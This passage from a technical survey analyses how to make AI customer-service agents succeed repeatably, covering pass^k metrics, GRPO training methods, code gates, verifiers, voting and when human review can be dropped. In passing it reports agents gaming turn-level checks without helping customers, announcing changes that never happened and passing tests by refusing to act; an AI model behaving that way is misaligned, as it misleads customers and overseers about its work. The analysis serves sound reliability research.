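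Each score averages four runs, so it does not show whether the same tasks passed every time. Zhao and colleagues also tracked the share of training tasks on which all eight rollouts succeeded, a crude pass^8. During training, this share rose for all three models, and the share on which all eight rollouts failed declined. The researchers take this as evidence that the models went from succeeding occasionally to succeeding consistently, but a higher average success rate would also produce both changes. The share of tasks with mixed results would be more informative, because it falls only if the all-success share gains more than the all-failure share loses.

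### Correcting rollouts that all fail

If all eight rollouts of a task fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) have the model repair one of these failed attempts. The model reruns the task in three extra roles, with access to the information the grader uses. As validator, it looks for a step that would make the attempt fail. As corrector, it rewrites that step in its own style without revealing the hidden information. As verifier, it rejects rewrites that leak the answer or invent a tool result.

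In one telecom task, a customer in France cannot send picture messages, and the agent tries to check the phone's network status itself. Only the customer can run that check, so the corrector replaces the tool call with a request for the customer to run it.

The training program discards a rewrite if the model would have been very unlikely to produce it without the hints. If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one failed rollout, so the model has a success in that group to learn from. The program also adjusts the weight of each token in the corrected steps by up to 20%, giving more weight to tokens that the hints made more likely, since these usually contain the correction.

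Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench's 114 telecom tasks and on Navigation, their own set of 150 requests for a route through several places, which the agent must resolve with real map tools. The baseline was the same model trained with plain GRPO. In telecom, pass^1 was 36.8% both before and after GRPO, so the baseline's scores are a good substitute for the untrained model's. In Navigation, GRPO had already raised pass^1 from 22.7% to 35.3%.

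The table's fifth column contains the beta estimate, with s fitted to the GRPO scores. The last column is pass@4 minus pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent passed in some but not all of four trials.

| Test and training | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 ÷ pass^1 | pass^4 expected from pass^1 | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GRPO | 36.8% | 10.5% | 0.29 | | 58.8% |
| Telecom, intervention | 61.4% | 31.6% | 0.51 | 30.6% | 60.5% |
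| Telecom, intervention without token weights | 60.5% | 20.2% | 0.33 | 29.6% | 68.4% |
| Navigation, GRPO | 35.3% | 24.7% | 0.70 | | 18.7% |
| Navigation, intervention | 57.3% | 39.3% | 0.69 | 45.5% | 26.7% |
| Navigation, intervention without token weights | 55.3% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 43.4% | 28.7% |

In telecom, intervention tripled pass^4 and raised its ratio to the average pass rate from 0.29 to 0.51. The higher average explains all of this. Tasks that the agent never passed in four trials fell from 35 to 9, and tasks that it always passed rose from 12 to 36, but tasks with mixed results barely changed, from 67 to 69. In Navigation, pass^4 rose by less than the average would predict, and mixed results became more common. This may be because the method intervenes only when all eight rollouts fail. If only one fails, training proceeds as in plain GRPO.

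Token weighting seems to have made success more repeatable. The telecom agent had almost the same pass^1 with and without the weights, but it passed 36 tasks in all four trials with them and 23 without. Chen and colleagues suggest that the weights help the model reproduce the corrected reasoning from one attempt to the next. However, the average success rate over the two trials behind pass@2 and pass^2, which is always half the sum of those scores, was 64.9% with the weights and 59.2% without. Some of the extra repeated success therefore came from a higher average. The gap of 13 tasks is also only about twice its standard error.

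They also trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and report its scores before training. For this model they give pass^k averaged over k = 1 to 4, which allows the same check.

| Test | pass^1, before and after intervention training | Average pass^k, before and after | Average pass^k expected from pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 39.3% → 74.7% | 26.2% → 68.7% | 63% |
| Telecom | 92.1% → 96.5% | 89.7% → 95.2% | 95% |
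| Shop | 82.5% → 88.6% | 71.1% → 81.1% | 80% |
| Airline | 60.5% → 82.0% | 47.0% → 70.5% | 73% |
| Claw-Eval-Hard20 | 26.3% → 85.0% | 19.9% → 74.0% | 80% |

The customer-service results are again close to the estimate based on the average. Results on Claw-Eval-Hard20, a set of 20 office and research tasks chosen because the untrained model rarely solved them, were below the estimate, but 20 tasks are too few to conclude much.

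Navigation is the exception. Plain GRPO, without intervention, raised the average pass^k to 66.3%, above the 59% predicted from the higher pass^1. On the older model, it reached 29.0%, against a predicted 24%. Ordinary outcome training can therefore make an agent more repeatable, as it did in some of the earlier mathematics experiments. Navigation has no simulated customer and requires one exactly correct final call, which may make it easier for the model to settle on a dependable routine.

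### Rewarding good service at limited cost

An agent can often please a customer by giving away money. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to handle complaints about food deliveries while issuing vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. For each turn of a conversation, they add up three terms and normalise the result:

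final satisfaction + score for the turn − λ × (1 if the agent issued a voucher, otherwise 0)

The simulated customer gives the satisfaction score. Another language model rates each turn as 0, 0.5 or 1 on principles such as empathy and compliance with business rules. A controller raises the penalty λ when vouchers are over budget and lowers it when they are under budget.

On the harder set of customers, the 14B model's satisfaction score rose from 1.88 to 3.05 out of 5, while its voucher rate fell from 37.9% to 27.5%. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 1.91 and issued vouchers in 70% of conversations. On τ²-bench, which was not used in training, the 14B model's pass^1 rose from 44.7% to 47.4% on shop tasks, from 16.0% to 28.0% on airline tasks and from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks. A version trained only to imitate examples scored 43.9%, 20.0% and 20.2%. These single-trial scores do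 not show whether pass^4 rose by more than the average success rate would predict.

The voucher budget is also an average, so an agent can meet it by giving vouchers in the most serious 30% of cases or by giving each customer a voucher at random 30% of the time. An agent that chooses at random would sometimes treat two people with the same complaint differently. To discourage that, a developer could run the agent on each complaint several times and penalise disagreement between its voucher decisions.

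### Making repeated success the target

None of these four methods rewards the agent for succeeding several times in a row. A developer could do so by running k rollouts of a task and giving a reward of 1 only if all of them succeed. The expected reward is then p^k, so training optimizes pass^k directly.

This reward would not work under GRPO, because every rollout in the group would get the same reward and all the weights would be zero. One solution gives rollout i the weight Q_i(R_i − b), where R_i is its own result, b is the task's usual success rate, and Q_i is 1 if all the other rollouts succeeded and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many groups, this weight moves the model in the direction that raises p^k. If one of eight rollouts fails, that rollout gets a negative weight. If two or more fail, every Q_i is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update.

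| Success rate on the task | Groups of eight with at most one failure |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 94% |

Rewarding an agent only when all k trials succeed makes rewards very sparse on hard tasks. An agent that starts with a 25% success rate would almost never be rewarded, so a developer would have to begin with ordinary rewards and increase k as the success rate rises.

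Another approach keeps the ordinary GRPO groups but multiplies each task's update by 8p^7, where p is the task's success rate estimated from earlier rounds. This factor is 0.06 for a task at 50%, 3.8 at 90% and 5.6 at 95%, so nearly solved tasks dominate training. The Thinkingbox training runs, by contrast, dropped tasks at 90% or above. Weighting does not produce more failures to learn from, though. The agent would also make little progress on harder tasks, and might end up dependable on a narrower range of requests.

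A developer could instead subtract a penalty for variance from the average reward. If the penalty is p(1 − p), the target becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which is the same as training for pass^2. Doubling the penalty gives 2p² − p, which falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25, so training would push the agent to give up on tasks it rarely solves.

Rewards for intermediate checks can provide a training signal even when every rollout succeeds. Suppose all eight rollouts refund the right order, but two skip the customer's confirmation. An outcome reward gives all eight the same score. If asking for confirmation earns an extra 0.2, GRPO gives the six rollouts that include it a weight of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. This could remove a bad habit before it causes a failure. Chen and colleagues' validator tests for missing confirmations, false claims and conversations that end too early, but only after a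 whole group has failed. A developer could also run it when just one rollout in a group of eight fails, to find the step that went wrong.

Someone has to write the checks, and an agent can satisfy them without helping the customer. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7B model on the turn scores alone, its logic score rose slightly, from 10.07 to 10.21 out of 12, but satisfaction fell from 2.74 to 2.42 and the voucher rate rose from 30.8% to 41.2%. Checks on the order of steps can also penalize valid alternatives and leave the agent with fewer ways around an obstacle. For reasons like these, Zhao and colleagues reward the agent only for completing the task, which lets it explore different routes.

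They also dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because it made correct tool use harder to learn. Adding a condition that every successful rollout must meet makes the reward sparser. Giving partial credit for stating those facts avoids this, but the developer then has to decide how much a correct explanation is worth compared with a correct refund.

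## Changing the system around the model to make success repeatable

A company that uses a model through an online service usually cannot retrain it to succeed more consistently. It can change the scaffold around the model, including the instructions, the tools, the checks on each call and the response to a failed attempt. Which of these changes helps depends on why the agent fails.

### Checks in code against broken rules

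In the car-insurance trial described earlier, the billing tool granted a third payment arrangement although the policy allowed only two. A short program, which researchers call a gate, could have stopped this by checking each proposed call before the scaffold ran it. The gate would count the arrangements on the customer's record and refuse the call if it found two. The agent would receive the refusal and the reason in place of the tool's usual result, and could explain the rule to the customer. A gate contains no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same call and records.

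Agents often break rules without getting any signal that could prompt a second attempt. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks ended with a wrong database and no tool error. They wrote four gates, which are checks that block disallowed actions. One blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance and flights already taken. The others block changes to the number of passengers, wrong baggage charges, and writes to a record that the agent has not read. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a program generate the gates from the policy document. Both groups ran the 50 airline tasks five times with gates and five times without.

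| Agent | Gates | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Written by hand | 29.6% → 42.0% | 8.0% → 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Written by hand | 61.2% → 71.6% | |
| Gemma 4 26B | Generated from the policy | 39.2% → 47.6% | 20.0% → 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generated from the policy | 22.8% → 46.8% | |

The hand-written gates made gpt-4o-mini more repeatable as well as more successful. By the beta estimate from the previous section, the higher average alone would have raised pass^5 to about 15%, but the measured figure was 26%. For Gemma, the estimate is 27% and the measured figure is 32%, a difference that chance could explain on 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues repeated their gpt-4o-mini test with 15 new trials per task and got almost the same gain in pass^1, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

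The best evidence that reasoning models still benefit from gates comes from GPT-5.2. The gates blocked at least one of its calls in 43 of 250 trials, spread over 18 tasks. On those tasks its success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%, and on the other 32 it fell by 2.5 points. The true overall gain could be small, because its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test. Neither group tested the most consistent models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Gates might still help those models, because a gate stops a rule violation whether the agent attempts it once in ten trials or every time.

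Part of the improvement may come from the agent making fewer changes to the database. An agent that refuses every customer can pass up to 48% of the airline tasks. With gates, Llama passed 117 of 250 conversations but made only 28 database changes, down from 413, so at least 89 of those passes involved no change. An airline would want separate scores for the tasks that require action before trusting the 46.8% pass rate.

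A gate that blocks the wrong calls makes an agent fail the same task every time. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the answer key and found that the cancellation gate was right about all 161 calls it blocked, while the baggage gate was wrong about 40 of 42. Removing the cancellation gate lowered pass^1, and removing any other gate they audited raised it slightly. Even when a block is correct, the agent may not find a permitted alternative. On one task, gpt-4o-mini kept making calls that the gate blocked and failed all five trials.

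Generated gates need checking too. Yu and colleagues have a language model match each sentence of the policy to a fixed list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy". They run this step five times and keep the rules that most runs produce. This process turned the retail policy's instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have succeeded. A program that compares the rules with the list of tools and their arguments caught this and similar defects, which affected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

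Some bad rules pass that comparison. The telecom policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over old conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful trials.

### Tools that refuse invalid changes

A developer can also put the rule inside the tool, so it applies to every agent that uses the tool. Many of the tools in τ²-bench's shop already work this way. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. Extra gates would mostly repeat these checks. When Reddy and colleagues tested gates on eight shop tasks, the pass rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. Chance could explain the drop, which came largely from a mistake in one gate.

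A gate can also enforce some rules about the conversation that a tool cannot check, such as getting the customer's agreement. The gate that Yu and colleagues built records facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's claim that the customer agreed does not count. Each change needs its own agreement. Missing agreement accounted for 61% of the blocked tool calls in the airline tasks and 84% in the shop tasks.

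In the shop, these gates barely changed the average pass rate (52.4% before, 50.2% after), and pass^4 fell from 24.6% to 22.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. But 52 of the 239 trials that passed the benchmark's final-state check without gates contained a policy violation, compared with 11 of 229 with gates. The share of all trials that passed without a violation rose by 6.8 points under a strict reading of the policy, but by only 0.7 points if one yes may cover several changes that the agent announced together.

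### Keeping the facts and rules in view

An agent can also fail because it overlooks something it read earlier, such as a rule on page three of the policy or the second half of the customer's request. One remedy is to make it reason before it acts. In March 2025, Anthropic tested a "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench. Willison (2025) points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool only adds the model's thought to the log. It gives the model a place to reason between reading a tool's result and making the next call. The table shows the scores on the airline tasks.

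| Setting | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 33.2% | 10.0% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking (reasoning before the reply) | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool with example reasoning in the instructions | 58.4% | 34.0% |

The tool alone raised the average but not the chance of five successes in a row. The large gain came when instructions told the model to list the relevant rules and showed it how to reason about them. Most of the rise in pass^5 follows from the higher average, which would give a pass^5 of about 29% by the beta estimate. The post's text gives slightly different averages for the first and last settings, 37.0% and 57.0%. On the easier shop tasks, the tool raised pass^1 from 78.3% to 81.2% without examples.

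These results date from 2025. Anthropic later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. The 2026 reasoning models already write out their thoughts, and many of the rule violations described earlier occurred after the agent had correctly stated the rule, so another pause to think is unlikely to help such an agent much.

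Other researchers put the missing information back into the model's input. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, read failed τ-bench conversations and found that agents forgot parts of the request, lost track of rules and confused tools with similar names. Their system repeats the customer's earlier messages alongside the newest one. One model call adds a short list of the relevant rules, and another lists the few tools most likely to help, with a one-line explanation of each.

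Mishra and colleagues tested this change of input with gpt-4o, running each task five times. The average success rate over the shop and airline tasks was 52.8%, against 51.4% for ordinary tool calling, but pass^5 was about 43%, 12.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calling. If both comparisons cover the same tasks, almost all of the gain is in repeatability, and this is one of the clearest improvements in consistency from a change of input. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also reports a pass^5 lead of 10 points before removing tasks with faulty answer keys or user instructions, and 16.1 points afterwards. They did not test a reasoning model, and a model that keeps better track of a long conversation may gain less.

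Their system also tells the agent to ask clarifying questions before it calls a tool, but adding this instruction alone to gpt-4o's ordinary tool calling lowered performance by 12%. Clarification helped newer models in the desktop tests described earlier, but the simulated user in those tests knew what the grading program expected.

### Verifying the result and trying again

Slips are errors that an agent makes on some attempts and avoids on others, so a second attempt often succeeds. The scaffold needs a verifier to tell it when to try again. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a verifier catches 90% of its failures and accepts every success. On the first attempt, 80% of trials succeed and the verifier catches another 18% as failures. The retry succeeds in 80% of those, which adds 14.4 points:

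0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.944

pass^8 rises from 17% (0.8^8) to 63% (0.944^8). This is a large return for one retry, but it depends on the verifier. If the verifier also rejects 10% of good attempts, the success rate is 92.8% and pass^8 is 55%.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but retries help less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose the agent still averages 80%, but because it always fails one task in ten and passes the other nine 89% of the time. One retry then raises the average to 89%, since retries don't help on the tasks it always fails.

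A good verifier uses information that the agent did not use or could not misread. In the case of Daniel Wright, the bank employee, the agent announced an upgrade that had not happened. A program that reread the access system after the conversation would have found his old read-only permission and triggered a retry. It would not have caught the third payment arrangement, because the record matched the agent's announcement, so that failure needed a gate.

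Asking the agent to review its own work is a weaker check. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, a gpt-4o agent that reflected on its previous actions had a pass^5 about six points lower than one using ordinary tool calling. When Gupta exposed agents to tool faults, the one that reflected on its failures recovered less often than the simpler agent and made more extra tool calls per fault (1.8 against 1.2). Both results come from older models, and Gupta's comes from only 20 tasks. Retries helped newer models in the desktop tests, but those gains depended on the benchmark's own grader, so they are an upper limit on what a company could expect from its own verifier.

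### Voting

With voting, the scaffold runs the agent several times and uses the most common answer, so it needs no verifier. If each of three independent runs is right with probability p and only one wrong answer is possible, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| One run | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely. It raises pass^8 from 43% to 80% for an agent that passes 90% of the time, but for an agent that passes 40% of the time, it makes a wrong answer more likely. Agent C from the earlier examples passes half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Voting would lower its average from 60% to 59.4% but raise its pass^8 from 21.5% to 40%.

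Runs of the same model are rarely independent, since they share the same misunderstandings. If an agent is right 90% of the time, and half of its errors come from a misreading that affects all runs together, a majority vote over three runs is right 94.2% of the time. This is a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 7.2 if the errors were independent. Adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 95%.

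Over a long task, voting on each step works better than voting on the finished result, because it corrects an error before the next step builds on it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used step-by-step voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each model call proposed one move, given little more than the current position and the strategy. For each move, the scaffold kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. It also threw out badly formatted answers, which are often a sign of muddled reasoning.

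If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake. A lead of four raises this to 99% and takes just over four calls per move. The system completed the puzzle with no errors and did not need a reasoning model. Meyerson and colleagues' informal condition for voting to work is that a correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely.

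In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) used a harder puzzle, in which two blocks of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, and found steps where that condition fails. They gave GPT-5.2 the winning strategy, set it to low reasoning effort and ran each version of the puzzle 50 times. The second column shows the share of puzzles solved with one answer per step, and the third shows the share solved with a vote that required a lead of three votes.

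| Checkers in each block | One answer per step | Voting on each step | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting almost solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 checkers but did not help with the 15-checker puzzle. That puzzle contains a few positions where GPT-5.2 is wrong more than half the time, so a larger vote would only make the wrong move more likely to win. The method in the last column has the model write out the next eight moves whenever its first answers disagree, and collects votes from sequences that start at the current and previous positions. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may then detect. The hard positions also differed between models, so a vote between models might get past some of them, though Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

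Both experiments used puzzles with a known strategy and no customer. In customer service, the scaffold could still use voting for tool calls. It would ask the model several times for its next action, compare the tool names and arguments, and make a change only if most of the proposals agree. Messages to the customer have no single correct wording, so they don't suit a vote by exact match. Voting would also do little to enforce the rules that agents break on nearly every attempt.

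### Giving the agent fewer ways to go wrong

A developer can leave fewer decisions to the model. In the earlier illustration, an agent that made 13 decisions in a shop conversation, and got each right 99% of the time, completed 88% of conversations and had a pass^8 of 35%. Suppose ordinary code identifies the customer, fetches the order, computes the refund and writes the ticket, leaving the model only five of the 13 decisions. The agent would then complete 95% of conversations and have a pass^8 of 67%. The code has to be right, and customers with unusual requests still need a way to leave the fixed sequence.

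A milder version rewrites the policy as a procedure. Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, a post on the consultancy's blog, describes turning τ²-bench policy text into a checklist of "check this, and if it is so, do that" steps. GPT-5-mini's pass^1 rose from 55% to 67.5% and its pass^2 from 40% to 50%. The agent succeeded more often, but its outcome consistency, calculated from these two scores, fell from 0.40 to 0.30. The scores would fit a test of only 20 tasks with two trials each, in which case the gain in pass^1 is five extra passes out of 40. Pass^2 is the chance of succeeding twice in a row, so its rise does not support Quesma's interpretation that retries became more effective.

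Reusing a plan across trials had mixed results in the desktop experiments, even when the plan drew on both earlier successes and failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues observe that a fully fixed program is reliable while conditions stay the same but can fail completely when they change. They suggest using a program for the overall structure and letting the model adapt within it.

Reducing the number of tools follows the same idea. An agent that sees only one flight-search tool cannot confuse it with a similar one. Mishra and colleagues' system shortlists tools this way, but their headline results measure the whole system, so they do not show how much the shortlist contributes. A shortlist can also cause failures by leaving out the right tool.

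### Actions that cannot be undone

Retrying whole trials or voting over them requires either a copy of the system or actions that the scaffold can reverse. A coding agent has both because it works on a copy of the project that it can discard. If an airline agent cancels a reservation, someone else may take the seat before the scaffold can restore it. A refund that has reached the customer's bank is even harder to reverse.

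Retrying can create a new error. With the verifier that rejects 10% of good attempts, 8% of all customers would receive a correct refund and then go through a second attempt. If the second attempt did not check for the first refund, about 6% of customers would receive two refunds. The refund tool can prevent this by blocking a second payment for the same order.

It is better to run the verifier or the vote before the action. In a dry run, the tool calculates what a call would do and returns the result without saving it, for example "refund $210 to the Visa card". The scaffold can check that result, or compare several proposals, before the database changes. With staged writes, the tools hold every change until the end of the conversation, when the scaffold applies them all if they pass the checks and discards them otherwise. Staged writes would suit the one-time exchange tool in τ-bench's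 shop, because the agent could still add an item that the customer mentions late.

Both ideas come from ordinary software practice, and none of the repeated-trial results above measures their effect. A staged change can become invalid, for instance if the seat sells before the conversation ends. The agent's later lookups also have to show the staged changes, or it may act on old information. Many outside services, such as email, offer no dry run, but the developer can at least put the irreversible step last, after the scaffold has checked everything else.

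*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that can require human confirmation before an agent's code runs. The scaffold scans the code for sensitive tools, such as those that change a database. If it finds one, it pauses until someone approves the call, unless the developer has configured automatic approval. Because the scan runs after the agent has written the code, the approver can see which tools the agent is about to use.

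A customer can confirm that the refund should go to the Visa card, but probably doesn't know the airline's policy and may approve a forbidden change. Confirmation therefore catches misunderstandings about what the customer wants, but a gate has to catch policy breaches. The confirmation message should be generated from the proposed tool call, because an agent that writes its own summary may describe one change and make another. Whether a member of staff should also approve the change depends on how often the agent fails and how serious a failure would be.

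### Time and money

Gates add the least overhead at run time, because they take microseconds and make no model calls. The alternative is to have a language model read the conversation before each change. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such system, PolicyGuard, and found that conversations took 74% longer on average, with 347 extra model calls over 250 airline conversations. Gates take more work to prepare, because someone has to define the conditions, audit the blocks and update the rules whenever the policy changes.

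Retries cost less than votes if a good verifier exists. With the verifier that accepts every success, the 80% agent needs a second attempt in 18% of cases, so it averages 1.18 attempts per task and succeeds 94.4% of the time. A majority vote of three takes three attempts and succeeds 89.6% of the time. At 50 cents per attempt, retrying costs an average of 59 cents per task plus the cost of the verifier, while voting costs $1.50. However, the 18% of cases that need a retry take longer, and in a live conversation those customers may have to answer the same questions again. The three runs for a vote can happen in parallel if they don't need the customer.

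The input system of Mishra and colleagues makes up to two extra model calls for each customer message, but its successful conversations were shorter than those of the ordinary tool-calling agent, by about three turns in the shop tasks and one in the airline tasks.

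## How reliable an agent must be to act without human review

Gates, retries and votes reduce an agent's failures but don't eliminate them, so a company still has to decide whether an employee should approve each action before it takes effect. Review costs money on every request but saves money only when the agent is wrong.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a review costs c, an uncorrected error costs L, and the agent fails on a share q of requests. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors, each review prevents an average loss of q × d × L. Dropping review saves money when that loss is smaller than c, which means

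q < c / (d × L)

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the reliability an agent needs to act without review depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch every error, the agent's failure rate q must be below 2/100, so it must succeed more than 98% of the time. If they catch 70% of errors, q must be below 2/70, so a success rate above 97.1% is enough.

Careless reviewers therefore lower the reliability an agent needs to work without review, which can be misleading. If they caught only one error in ten, the formula would show that any agent above 80% costs less without review. At exactly 80%, the average cost per request is $20 either way, since a reviewed agent loses $18 in missed errors and the review costs $2. Both arrangements are bad, and the company should improve its reviewing or give the work back to staff. The formula compares only reviewed and unreviewed use of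 the same agent, so the company also has to consider what an employee would cost, including the employee's own mistakes.

Other costs change the required reliability slightly. If correcting a caught error takes $10 of someone's time, a review that catches every error saves $90 per error, and the required reliability falls from 98% to 97.8%. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of good actions, at $10 each, the average cost of a review rises to about $2.50 and the required reliability falls to 97.2%.

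### One kind of request at a time

An agent's average success rate can be high enough to skip review even when one kind of request needs it. Suppose nine requests in ten are address changes, which the agent handles correctly 99.5% of the time, and the tenth is a refund, which it handles correctly 90% of the time. The average is 98.55%, above the threshold for skipping review. Without review, 100 requests lose an average of $145. Reviewing all of them costs $200. Reviewing only the refunds costs $20 and leaves an average loss of $45 on address changes, for a total of $65.

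Real success rates can vary even more. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's success rates for tasks its researchers hand to agents: 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models. OpenAI warns that such figures also depend on which tasks employees choose to delegate. None of these rates is close to 98%. Even at 79%, a $2 review by a perfect reviewer pays for itself whenever an error costs more than about $9.50.

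A company can also sort requests by the agent's stated confidence and let it act alone on the ones it is surest about. This works only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time may be right 70% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to check. In their tests, discrimination generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

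### Expensive and irreversible errors

L is an average, and rare expensive errors can dominate it. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $50,000, the average is $599 and the required reliability rises from 98% to 99.7%. This calculation still assumes the company can absorb its losses over time. An error that could bankrupt the company calls for a hard limit, such as a cap on transfer size, however rarely the agent fails.

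An agent's error can make the company that deploys it legally liable. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

Errors that staff can undo are much cheaper. If the company finds nine errors in ten the next day and reverses each for $5, the average error costs $14.50 and the required reliability drops to 86%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the nonprofit MLCommons, ranks agents' actions largely by how hard they are to reverse. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible.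 Hsu and colleagues say that a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

### How many clean trials it takes

An agent that fails with probability q passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. If the agent passes all n trials, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%, since an agent with a higher failure rate would pass them all even less often. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − q is about −q when q is small, so the bound is about 3/n.

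The table applies this to a $2 review by reviewers who catch everything.

| Cost of an error | Success rate needed | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | about 15 |
| $100 | 98% | about 150 |
| $1,000 | 99.8% | about 1,500 |
| $10,000 | 99.98% | about 15,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the test allows one failure. An agent that barely meets this standard will usually fail such a test. Even an agent that succeeds 99.95% of the time, with half the allowed failure rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

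According to Rabanser and colleagues, agent benchmarks typically report a single run of each task. Those that measure repeated success mostly use between 3 and 20 trials per task. If an agent succeeds in all of its trials, the upper bound on its failure rate for that task is 45% after five trials and 14% after 20. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports. On that evidence alone, the model's success rate on any one of those questions could be as low as 55%.

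Pooling trials from many tasks gives a larger sample, but the trials must not be selected by their results. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 trials on each of 231 Thinkingbox tasks. Those 4,620 trials contain no failures only because the count excludes every task that had one.

Repeating the same tasks is also a poor substitute for testing new ones. Suppose a tester runs 30 refund tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. The 3,000 trials show that the agent is dependable on those 30 refunds. But if 5% of real refunds have a feature that always makes the agent fail, a random set of 30 would include none of them 21% of the time. For failures of this sort, the sample size is 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

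Even a large and varied test may not resemble the requests that the company receives. Classical reliability engineering calculates a failure rate over a known distribution of demands. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no such fixed distribution, because they may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Databases and tools also change after the test. High benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capability.

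A trial period with human review avoids much of this problem, because the trials are real requests. The evidence is weaker if reviewers miss errors. If they catch 70% of errors and report none in n requests, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/(0.7n), so showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,300 requests. At $2 each that is $8,600, which the company would have spent on reviews anyway. Once it drops review, it stops seeing most errors, so it should keep checking a random sample. Checking one request in 20 costs an average of 10 cents per request, but collecting another 3,000 checks then takes 60,000 requests.

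### A higher bar and shorter tasks

The reliability a company requires also limits the length of the tasks it can hand over. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

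For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the tasks the agent can handle at least fivefold, and it still fails one time in five. A logistic curve through these two points would reach 98% success at a task length of ten minutes or less, and 99.9% at a few seconds.

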